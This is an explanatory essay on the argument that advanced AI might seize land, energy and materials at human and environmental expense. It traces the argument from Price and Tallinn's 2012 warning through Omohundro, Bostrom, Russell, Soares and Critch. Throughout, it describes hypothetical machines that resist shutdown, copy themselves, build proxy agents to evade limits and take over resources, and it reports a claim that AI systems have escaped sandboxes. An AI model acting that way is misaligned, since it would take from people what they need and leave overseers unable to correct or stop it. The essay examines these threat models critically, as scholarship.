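# The concern that advanced machines will direct resources to their own goals at the expense of human values and the environment

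## What the 2012 warning said and the ideas behind it

Some philosophers and computer scientists fear that advanced machines will direct resources to their own goals, at the expense of people and the environment. This is one of several arguments for treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to humanity. It requires machines that are very good at getting results and whose goals give no weight to people, but they need not be conscious or hate anyone. If such machines used up the land, energy or materials on which people depend, people would suffer as a side effect. The philosopher Huw Price brought this worry to a wide public in November 2012, and a news agency story that month reported it in a single sentence.

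### The report of November 2012

In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) reported for the Associated Press on 25 November that Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn planned to found a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy there. Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, had helped to found the internet phone service Skype. They used "existential risk" to mean, roughly, a catastrophic danger to the human species that arises from human technology.

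According to Hui, Price thought the exact dangers were hard to predict, but said that advanced technology could become a threat once computers began to direct resources towards their own goals, at the expense of human concerns such as environmental sustainability. This is Hui's paraphrase, so the exact wording should not be given much weight. She quoted him directly as saying that people would then face "machines whose interests don't include us", rather than malicious ones. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* includes the same remark, from the news agency AFP, under a picture of the Terminator, the kind of hostile machine Price was not warning about.

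The sentence about resources has better support than one reporter's summary, because Price and Tallinn had made the same case in a joint article that year. The American magazine Reason's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords* reprints long extracts. Almost everything people value, they wrote, including survival itself, matters to us because of an evolutionary history that we share with other animals but not with computer programs. So nobody should expect intelligent machines to share human values by default, or to be hostile, since hostility is an animal emotion too. The machines might instead be indifferent, caring about us as much as we care about insects on a windscreen, and people would risk handing control of the planet to intelligences with no interest in "life and a sustainable environment". Price and Tallinn attribute this argument to "the pessimists" and never fully endorse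 it.

The partnership began in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when Tallinn and Price shared a taxi and Tallinn said he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, a blog post of 31 August 2011, reports that Tallinn had told a conference in the city the day before that he feared AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. Price later introduced Tallinn to Rees. According to CSER (2021), the founders wanted different things from the centre: links with the British government, more impact for the topic, and in-depth academic research. Since November 2023 the centre has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, a larger body that the University of Cambridge introduced in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*.

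The University of Cambridge's announcement of the centre traced the worry to I. J. Good, a mathematician who predicted in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion" by producing ever better machines. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) compares AI to a suspicious package and discusses the novelist Vernor Vinge's quip that computers will be as smart as people, "but only briefly".

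### The gorilla comparison

In the university's announcement, Price asked readers to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species. He said gorillas are going extinct because people control environments in ways that suit people and harm gorillas, not because people are actively hostile to them. Hui gives a broader version, in which humans spread across the planet and use up what other animals depend on. The comparison is now called "the gorilla problem", a name that Shah, in *Can We Really Control AI?*, credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

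The comparison with gorillas shows that one species can ruin another without wishing it harm, if it is better at rearranging the world and has other goals. In their joint article, Price and Tallinn wrote only that hostility is not the cause "on the whole", presumably because hunters do kill gorillas. But clearing a forest for crops would be enough to ruin the gorillas, even without hunting.

The gorilla comparison is weaker as a forecast. People harm gorillas because both need some of the same land, but machines may not need what people need. Gorillas also did not design people or control their energy supply. And human dominance has not been bad for every species. Price names cockroaches, rats and our gut bacteria as possible winners. In an interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that Worldcrunch published in English, Tallinn leaves the outcome open, saying that people can choose to protect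 the gorillas' environment or destroy it. On that reading, the comparison shows a loss of control, but it would take a further argument to show that extinction would follow.

### Price's fuller argument

Two months after the news report, Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, set out his reasoning under three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on a limited supply of energy, and it had to start from whatever animals existed before.
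2. Contingent or not, this intelligence is essential to us. It makes us more or less who we are, and it accounts for our success.
3. Technology is likely to let us get round the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by constructing machines with comparable abilities.

Price pictures human intelligence as Mount Fuji, on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. In this picture, the third proposition means that somebody may soon build higher peaks, in shapes we cannot imagine.

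He expected most resistance to the third. Some critics object that nobody knows what intelligence is, and he replies by asking what it does. Humans are distinguished from other species today by their much greater control over their environment. The test for a machine is then whether it could control the environment better than humans do, which can be stated without the word "intelligence". It is hard to see why a machine would need to write philosophy or appreciate the sublime to do this, so it is no comfort that computers may never do either.

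Price has two more replies to those who think machines will never get that far. The first is that biology has already produced intelligence from the material in our skulls, so whoever understands how it works can in principle reproduce it. The second is that anyone who thinks machines must stop at some level, such as that of fish or early mammals, has to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. He concedes that biology might have reached the maximum possible intelligence, or that we might not be able to work out how the brain produces it for the foreseeable future.

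The three propositions support the claim that machines may come to control the environment better than people, but none of them mentions goals or resources. Price moves from control to harm in a single paragraph about "dumb optimizers", machines with rather simple goals, such as producing IKEA furniture, that work out that they could raise their output astronomically by taking over resources we need to survive. He presents this as what worried people often say. He remarks that nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, and asks whether that makes it any less dangerous. The word "dumb" can mislead because it describes only the goal. The factory would need enormous skill to find such a plan and carry it out against resistance. The example therefore relies on the idea that great ability can go with a trivial aim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.

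Price was less sure of all this than the headlines suggested. He claimed no great expertise, and wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, though he added that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic. He saw no compelling grounds for confidence that we would come through the change in reasonable shape, and thought this was itself a cause for concern. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison with wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when the risk of an accident is low. More than once he asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on the comfortable answer. This is a decent argument for paying people to study the problem, which is what the founders wanted, but Price didn't estimate how likely the disaster is.

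### Goals, indifference and misalignment

In this argument, a machine has its "own goals" if its behaviour steers towards some outcome across a range of circumstances, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. It does not need an inner life. A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve something else. The factory's final goal is to make furniture, and its instrumental goals are to get timber and electricity.

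Tallinn's standard example is the off switch. He told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that a machine's aim is to do its job, not to survive, but if it understands that it cannot do the job once somebody turns it off, it will look for ways to prevent that. In a talk for the website Edge, he said that autonomous systems that can model what their creators do will have "instrumental reasons" to disable the switch. A chess computer has no such reasons because it does not know that it exists in a world where people can unplug it. The danger he describes therefore grows with a system's understanding of its own situation, whatever its final goal.

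*Indifference* means giving no weight, for or against, to human welfare or to living things. A system is *misaligned* when it has goals, or behaves in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not want. A system can have either property without the other. An ordinary chess program does what its makers want, though it is indifferent to human welfare. A machine that locked people indoors to keep them safe would be misaligned without being indifferent. The 2012 warning concerns powerful systems that are both indifferent and misaligned.

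Tallinn said in the German interview that people might build such a machine because they do not fully understand their own values, which also change over time, and so cannot simply program them in. The argument from evolutionary history is weaker now, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and so share something of our history. Still, a system may predict very accurately what people value without pursuing any of it.

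### Why sustainability

Environmental sustainability belongs in a warning about the end of humanity for two reasons. People value forests, rivers and other species, and would count their loss as a harm even if everyone lived through it. People also need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a tolerable climate to live. A machine with no stake in either would have no reason of its own to stop damaging the environment before the damage threatened human survival. Tallinn made the connection himself when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* asked him what deadly power AI could develop. He answered that the environment was what truly worried him. People already do a lot of damage because they don't care, he said, and something smarter than us would also have power over the environment without caring what we need to survive.

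Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) goes further. It classes superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, as fundamentally an environmental risk, because the arguments that it would cause human extinction apply equally to the whole biosphere. That follows if the machine kills by taking resources that all life shares, but not if it attacks people because they might interfere with it, since forests could then thrive.

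### How Tallinn puts it in 2026

In late April 2026, Hsu asked Tallinn for the current version of the warning in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an episode of Hsu's podcast *Manifold*. Tallinn now talks more about AI's independence than its superior intelligence. He mainly argues that we may be heading for "self-sustaining AI", which can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without help from people. Once that exists, he says, pulling the plug becomes much harder. He compares it to COVID, which is still going even though people sort of pulled the plug on it.

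He also described a route to it, though he warned that it has too many steps to be very likely. In this scenario, the economy gradually shifts from serving people to serving AIs, and replaces people wherever they slow things down. Robots build the data centres and then guard them. Eventually data centres compete with farms for land and displace them, because AI has no use for agriculture, and people may starve. The scenario supplies a mechanism for the 2012 sentence about resources, and it doesn't depend on a secret plan.

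According to Tallinn, AI in April 2026 could not yet develop and maintain its own infrastructure, so people could still switch it off. But he believed that existing systems had already escaped several times from their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them.

Tallinn told Hsu that nobody knows how the future will unfold, and he avoids giving a probability of doom for fear that it would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say that the odds would look like about 80% if he gave up working on the problem altogether. He has also put money into AI development, as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

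### The five premises

Taken together, the news report, the two articles and the interviews contain an argument with five premises:

1. Machines become better than people at controlling the environment.
2. Their goals leave people out.
3. Those goals call for resources that people need.
4. The machines take enough of those resources to do serious harm.
5. People cannot stop them.

All five premises have to hold for the warning to come true in the form Price gave it. Tallinn declined to give Hsu a detailed scenario because every added detail makes a story less likely, and every added premise has the same effect. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Each chance has to take the earlier premises into account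 because the premises support one another. A machine that controls the environment better than people do is, almost by definition, hard for people to stop, so anyone who accepts the first premise already has much of the case for the fifth.

The founders did not argue equally for all five claims. Price's essay is nearly all about the first. The joint article defends the second, though some critics, whom Price answered in 2023, hold that the goals to worry about are those of companies and governments. The founders support the third with the furniture factory example, which rests on a more general argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that almost any final goal makes resources worth having. The fourth is about amounts of land, energy and heat, and the founders offer little support for it beyond the examples of the gorillas and of data centres crowding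 out farms. Tallinn's remarks on off switches and self-sustaining AI bear on the fifth.

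## The case that almost any goal leads a machine to take resources

The problem with Price's furniture factory may apply to machines with almost any goal. According to an argument that took shape in the decade before his warning, a powerful machine built to play chess or calculate the digits of pi would have the same reason to take land, energy and materials. If that is right, giving such a machine a harmless job is not enough to make it safe.

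### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro gave the argument its general form. In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The transcript of his March 2008 talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives a shorter version of the argument.

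He starts by defining an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The system can have any goal and be built in any way.

Inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that is safe from all such losses behaves as if it had a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and chose the action with the highest average number given its beliefs. Omohundro expected systems that can rewrite their own software to move towards this ideal by removing their inconsistencies to avoid the waste.

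The "drives" then follow. A robot built to play chess can't play if it is switched off, so it acts to stay on. It may also stop playing if somebody rewrites its utility function, so it protects the function. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. The theorem doesn't limit what a utility function may contain, so the conclusion about resources depends entirely on the claim that they help with almost any goal.

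Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He was describing sufficiently powerful systems that people had designed carelessly, and he ended the talk by urging designers to build in human values.

### Bostrom's two theses

The best-known example is older than Omohundro's paper. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The superintelligence turns the whole Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. At the time, Bostrom also thought a superintelligence could end environmental destruction, among other things, and that building one with great care, as soon as possible, seemed to carry the least overall risk.

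In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separated two claims that the paperclip story combines. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still sacrifice a planet to make paperclips, although many people's first reaction is that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are not worth it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, even a perfect knowledge of ethics would not change the machine's goal. If he was wrong, the machine might still have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom can also accept that a being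 blind to moral truth is not fully rational, because it could still be superb at planning.

The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it has small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't cover which combinations engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom separately claims that a superintelligence caring only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is much less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing, than it seemed in 2012, when many people pictured programmers writing a goal by hand.

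The second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom takes most care over resources, arguing that their value depends on what the available technology can do with them. He is answering the fair objection that people pile up wealth largely for comfort and status, so a machine with no body and no rivals might want only enough hardware to run its own mind. An advanced machine could use extra matter and energy to think faster and for longer, make backups and build defences. Acquiring more would also become very easy, since a single self-copying space probe could start colonising a large part of the universe.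 Even a machine that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources elsewhere, to protect the planet and to calculate how best to use it.

Heavily discounting the future would not necessarily stop a machine from taking resources either. The machine would put little value on what a later probe will bring back in a hundred million years, but it would discount the resources needed to launch that probe by the same factor.

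Bostrom's qualifications narrow the claim considerably. A machine that can't expand easily may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. Equally powerful rivals may already hold the resources, and he admits that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would act if it suspected that others existed. The argument is therefore strongest for what he calls a *singleton*, here a superintelligence with no serious opposition. Even then, showing that resources are useful for a goal does not show that a machine will seize them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources can become valuable as a means, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the inference.

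### Why anyone would build a machine that leaves people out

The two theses allow for a machine that takes everything, but they don't explain why people would make one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the ordinary way of building AI leads to such a machine. In what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works in Go, where the objective is easy to state. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that in the real world people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, and that a capable machine will pursue what they wrote. Russell compares this to the stories in which a genie grants someone three wishes and the person always uses the third to undo the first two.

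So for Russell the machine's "own goals" are human goals, badly specified. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, likewise holds that an AI's ends are imposed from outside, by its designers, training and deployment. On Fourie's reading of Aristotle, once a system has an end and pursues it for long enough, certain means become necessary to that end. He concludes that people should expect to manage an AI's tendencies to seek these means, since they cannot simply remove them as faults, but he concedes that empirical evidence about these tendencies is limited.

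Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. They think that even a perfect statement of what people want would be little use, because developers can't reliably build it into the machine. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview about the book, Soares says that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers understand the process that shapes a system to do well on its training data, but not the resulting system.

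His main analogy is with food. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily while such foods were scarce but stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos. Similarly, an AI may help people throughout its training while pursuing a goal that merely coincides with helping. Once it is clever enough to create new options for itself, pursuing that goal may no longer help people.

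Soares expects very smart machines to start rearranging the world for "their own weird purposes". They would use the Earth's resources, and people would die in the process. Yudkowsky made the same point years earlier in a much-quoted line, saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

Soares argues that the good behaviour of today's chatbots is no evidence either way, because a system with strange drives would also look helpful in training. He puts more weight on the failures. Some chatbots have encouraged users experiencing psychosis, although the same chatbots, if asked, say that such a person should get some sleep. This is good evidence that training can fail to produce what its developers intended. But an imperfectly trained system that mostly cared about its users would also sometimes fail in this way. The analogy doesn't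 settle the matter either, because people who eat Oreos still eat vegetables and still have some children. Soares's conclusion requires that the machine's final goals leave almost no room for people, and the failures alone can't show that.

### Three routes to harm

These authors all describe disasters without hatred, but they have different causes in mind, and it helps to keep the causes apart.

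A machine can cause harm as a side effect of its work. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines people asking a machine to undo the rise in ocean acidity caused by carbon dioxide from the air. The machine finds a fast chemical reaction that does this but also uses up oxygen that people need to breathe. A different reaction that left the oxygen alone would serve the machine's goal just as well, because the machine isn't trying to collect oxygen.

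A machine can also cause harm through *consumption*, by using what people depend on as an input. The furniture factory does this when it plants timber on farmland. It would make less furniture if it spared the farmland, which distinguishes consumption from a side effect. A machine that cared about people even slightly would avoid a side effect if it had an equally good method that did so, but it would avoid consumption only if it cared enough to give something up.

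In the third route, *removal*, the machine kills or disables people because of what they might do to it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence calculating pi would have reason to eliminate potential threats, and he adds in a note that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Such a machine could therefore destroy us by the second route or the third.

| Author | Main route | The author's case |
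|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Consumption | A chess robot takes matter and energy, and also fights attempts to switch it off |
| Bostrom | Consumption and removal | A machine calculating pi gathers unlimited resources and eliminates threats |
| Russell | Side effects | A machine repairs the oceans and uses up oxygen |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Consumption | Machines rearrange the world for purposes nobody chose |
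| Price | Consumption | A furniture factory takes over what people need to survive |

In the interview, Soares calls the deaths a side effect, but he attributes them to machines "using the world's resources towards their own ends", which is consumption in the sense used here.

The harm Price warns of could come from side effects and consumption alone. The ruin of the gorillas and the damage done by his furniture factory do not depend on anyone fighting back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, includes in a single "extinction doctrine" both a sudden hostile takeover and a slow transfer of control as AI replaces people in the economy and in politics. Only the takeover requires machines to act against people.

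A machine might well remove people anyway. If they notice that it is using up their farmland, they will try to stop it and so become obstacles. But their removal would be a consequence of the conflict over resources, and the warning doesn't depend on it. People might fail to stop the machine for more ordinary reasons, such as relying on it for food and power.

The routes also differ in how many people they would kill. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive. A machine that is trying to get rid of people has a reason to look for survivors, but one that only consumes farmland does not, and people on land it doesn't use might live on. Some side effects, however, would reach everyone, such as the loss of oxygen.

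### How much the factory would take

A small calculation shows how much the exact form of a goal matters. Suppose Price's factory can divide a stock of land in any proportion, taking a share $x$ for timber and leaving $1-x$ to people and other living things. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to what it leaves, compared with a weight of 1 on furniture. An indifferent machine has $w=0$.

Suppose first that the machine chooses $x$ to make this as large as possible:

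$$\ln(x) + w\ln(1-x)$$

With the logarithm, $\ln$, each doubling of a share adds the same value, so the first few fields matter far more than the last few. Taking a little more land adds value at the rate $1/x$ and loses it at the rate $w/(1-x)$. The two rates are equal when

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

With $w=0$ the machine takes everything. With $w=0.01$ it takes 99%, and with $w=1$ it takes half.

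Now suppose that every field is worth the same as every other, so that the machine maximises

$$x + w(1-x) = w + (1-w)x.$$

Whenever $w$ is below 1, the machine takes all the land, because it always does better with more. This is true even at $w=0.99$, when it values a field left to people almost as highly as a field of timber.

Indifference is enough for disaster under either formula, because if more land helps the goal at all and nothing counts against taking it, the machine does best by taking all of it. But the second formula shows that a machine can care about people quite a lot and still take everything, if it cares slightly more about furniture and each extra field is worth at least as much to it as the last.

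In this model, if the machine puts a very high value on the last of people's land, they are guaranteed a share even when $w$ is small. Mixing the two formulas shows that it isn't enough for the machine to value each extra piece of furniture less than the one before. A machine that maximises $\ln(x) + w(1-x)$ does this, but still takes everything for any $w$ up to 1. If it instead maximises $x + w\ln(1-x)$, it values every piece of furniture equally and leaves people a share $w$, which is 1% when $w=0.01$.

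People guaranteed a share of resources could still be left with far too little. At today's yields, 1% of the world's farmland would feed roughly 1% of its people. Whether a machine that cared about us a little would keep the Earth habitable is a separate dispute.

The model also leaves out the resources that a machine must usually use to take more. Even an indifferent machine will stop seizing land when taking another field would use more resources than the field would provide. And an indifferent machine that needed human carpenters to make furniture would leave land to feed them. Bostrom allows for such cases but warns against relying on them, because the machine's behaviour will change at once if it comes to expect more digits of pi, or more furniture, from a world without people.

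Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), *Human Compatible* has three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. In the furniture case, $w$ becomes the value people put on the land, which the machine doesn't know. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to people caring nothing for a certain forest, and a 10% chance to their valuing it at twenty times the furniture it would make. The average weight is then 2. Under the second formula, a machine using this average would leave the whole forest standing, and it would have good reason to ask before cutting anything. But somebody has to build a machine that really has this objective, and Yudkowsky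 and Soares think nobody knows how to do that.

### Would a fixed target stop the taking?

The obvious fix is to ask the machine for a fixed amount. A factory with an order for 1,000 sofas would seem to need no more resources once it has made them.

Bostrom argued that a machine might keep acquiring resources even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has made exactly 32 paperclips to the right specification. If it maximises the probability of success, it has a reason to keep checking, and to acquire more resources for the checking.

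As an invented example, suppose the sofa factory is 99% sure that it has filled the order, and each new inspection removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection makes it 99.9% sure and the second 99.99%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but never zero. If inspecting has no downside for the machine's goal, and no other action would serve that goal better, the machine will keep inspecting forever.

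Bostrom states those conditions himself, and in theory it is easy to design a goal that doesn't meet them. If the machine counted each inspection as a loss worth one millionth of a completed order, it would stop after four, because a fifth would add only 0.9 millionths to its probability of success. It would also stop if its goal were to become 99% sure and then shut down. So a machine with a fixed target can stop taking resources if its goal includes a penalty for using them or a level of certainty at which to stop. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly proposes building systems that people could satisfy with few resources, as a fallback in case nobody can make AI robustly safe.

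Designers would need to write the limit carefully. Omohundro thinks that a machine given a revulsion against changing its own code might build "proxy agents" to do the forbidden work. A machine might get around a limit on its own resource use in the same way, so the limit has to cover whatever the machine causes others to use as well. The machine would also still have reason to protect itself until it had finished the order.

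Fixed targets do much less to prevent side effects. Russell's ocean machine has a fixed target, a particular acidity, and could stop once the water reached it, but by then the oxygen would be gone.

### Environmental goals and the risk to all life

Russell's ocean example counts against answering Price by giving machines an environmental goal, because the machine in the story is told to repair the environment and succeeds. The chemistry is invented. A careful engineer would ask about the air because people need to breathe, but nobody wrote that need into the machine's objective. An instruction to cut carbon emissions or protect a forest leaves out most of what people value, just as an instruction to make furniture does, and a powerful enough machine could sacrifice the rest to carry it out.

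Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Salon article calling superintelligence an environmental risk, thinks nobody could write a complete list of what a machine should leave alone, because each new restriction leaves another gap. In Torres's examples, a machine told to cure cancer turns the planet into cancer laboratories, and one told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the planet into a computer. A machine told to bring about world peace might launch every nuclear weapon, because without people there would be no war. If that were forbidden, it might put everyone in suspended animation.

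Torres compares this with climate change, which nobody intended when they burned fossil fuels, and recalls that people first welcomed cars as a solution to urban pollution. Torres calls for a protest movement like Extinction Rebellion to press governments to strictly regulate or halt research into human-level AI. Torres thinks the loss would be so large that even a low probability of it would justify this.

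A machine that consumed resources would threaten forests as much as cities. One that removed humans might spare other species, depending on the weapon, but the nuclear war in Torres's example is meant to destroy the whole biosphere. Side effects would also harm some species more than others, and in Russell's story, some microbes would outlast us because they live without oxygen. The comparison with climate change fails in one respect, because scientists can measure how fast the climate is changing but have no comparable measurement for a machine that nobody has built.

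## The case that competition would divert resources without any machine planning it

Torres's comparison with climate change also fits the argument that machines could take over land, water and energy without any machine intending or foreseeing it, much as people warmed the planet. Some writers think this could happen through competition, because firms and machines that happen to gather more resources grow and spread while the rest shrink. This process doesn't require the planning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, in which a powerful machine works out that it needs resources and goes after them.

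### The production web

The most detailed story of this kind comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web" of automated companies. "Multipolar" means that many powerful systems or organisations exist at once. The story runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work.
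2. The software spreads through almost every industry, because companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another. Manufacturers with robots join them, and the group can soon keep going without supplies from anyone else.
4. One company produces software that can do engineering, which includes improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies. The workers get generous retirement packages.
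5. People enjoy plentiful and very cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Nobody can easily prove harm in court, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are doing well.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
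7. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. In the end people can no longer survive.

Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its true objective is a large set of opaque numbers inside the software, which developers tuned during the early boom to get good business results.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated organisations give people free houses, then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces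 five more every day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 1.7 million in eight days ($6^8$).

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches the same outcome whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course by replacing slow ways of producing things, including those that rely on people, with faster ones. But Critch wrote every version of the story to end the same way, so the versions illustrate robustness and are not evidence for it.

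Each telling gives only a sentence to the final step, the one that matters most for Price's warning. Farmland has owners, so companies could get it by outbidding farmers. Air and much fresh water are *common-pool resources*, stocks that are open to many users and collapse if those users take too much. A fishery is the usual example. Suppose 100 firms share an underground water supply, and each load of water earns £1 for the firm that pumps it but causes £3 of damage, shared equally among all 100. The firm bears only 3p of the damage, so it keeps pumping, although each load leaves the group £2 worse off.

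Firms that depend on a shared resource have a reason to agree on a limit to its use, as fishing communities sometimes do. Automated firms that didn't need drinking water would have no such reason to conserve it, so they could cooperate perfectly with one another and still leave people without any.

### Growth as the thing selected

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, sets out an economic theory for this idea in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He assumes that engineers have already worked out how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that it emerges under neoliberal policies, by which he means that governments create and support markets but avoid interfering in them.

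Several schools of economics hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth. Managers may want growth, but the tendency doesn't depend on them, because faster-growing firms come to make up more of the economy anyway. Growth relies heavily on *retained earnings*, the money that firms keep after paying everyone else. Pueyo writes these, for all firms together, as

$$RE = F_E(R, L, K) - wL - (i + \delta)K - g$$

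$F$ is what firms produce from natural resources $R$, labour $L$ and capital $K$ (such as machines), given the state of the environment $E$. From this they pay wages $w$, returns to owners $i$, the cost of wear and tear $\delta$ and net taxes $g$. The full version includes many kinds of resources, labour and capital.

He then asks what would happen to each term if technology were close to its limits and governments interfered little. Wages would fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to zero if machines were cheaper. Payments to owners would fall too, because a firm that pays dividends has less to reinvest than one with no effective owner. Governments would mostly serve markets and negotiate taxes with firms. Eventually firms would produce mainly for other firms' investment, which Pueyo says would serve no purpose.

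Nothing in the equation protects a river except its effect on production. Greater efficiency wouldn't protect it either, because of the *rebound effect*, in which people respond to a saving by using more. If a factory halves the energy in each chair but makes three times as many chairs, it uses 50% more energy. Pueyo notes that maturing ecosystems also become more efficient, but he expects firms that maximise growth to put the savings into expansion and disrupt ecosystems everywhere.

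Less predictably, he suggests that people might keep their jobs because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need increasingly scarce minerals. He takes little comfort from this, since he thinks firms would manage workers ruthlessly and advertising could make people addicted to both work and consumption.

Pueyo also answers Bostrom's suggestion that even a minute share of an astronomically rich economy would be a fortune. If most of the growth is in online services while food stays scarce, a minute share of income will buy very little food. Suppose people receive 1% of all income and machines receive the rest. If people spend everything on land and the machines spend a tenth of their income on it, people get about 9% of the land:

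$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.099} \approx 0.09$$

The economy could grow a thousandfold without changing that figure. But rising prices would make the people who owned the land at the start rich, so people's outcomes depend heavily on who owns what.

Pueyo's ecological analogies are less convincing. When an ecosystem reaches its limits, species that process more information often replace others, and he thinks machines could similarly replace people. He compares people living off the profits of automated firms to parasites, which survive high death rates by reproducing intensively. Shareholders can't do that, so he expects firms to get rid of them. But shareholders, unlike parasites, can sue the firm or appoint new managers, so the analogy works only if they have already lost that power.

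Pueyo thinks growth-driven policy makes the danger worse because it removes the checks that could interrupt selection. Governments that have handed decisions to global markets find it hard to take them back, and harder still once everyone depends on the firms' computers. Competition for growth also occurs outside neoliberal economies, and centrally planned states racing to build weapons could reward the same ruthlessness.

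He finds some hope in the rich having a selfish reason to support reform, since they would lose their places too. His remedy is *degrowth*, a move to a smaller economy with more sharing and democratic control. He wants buyers to use audited scores of firms' social and environmental performance to favour those that pay good wages and use few resources. He admits that the uncertainty in all this is vast.

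### Caps on resource use

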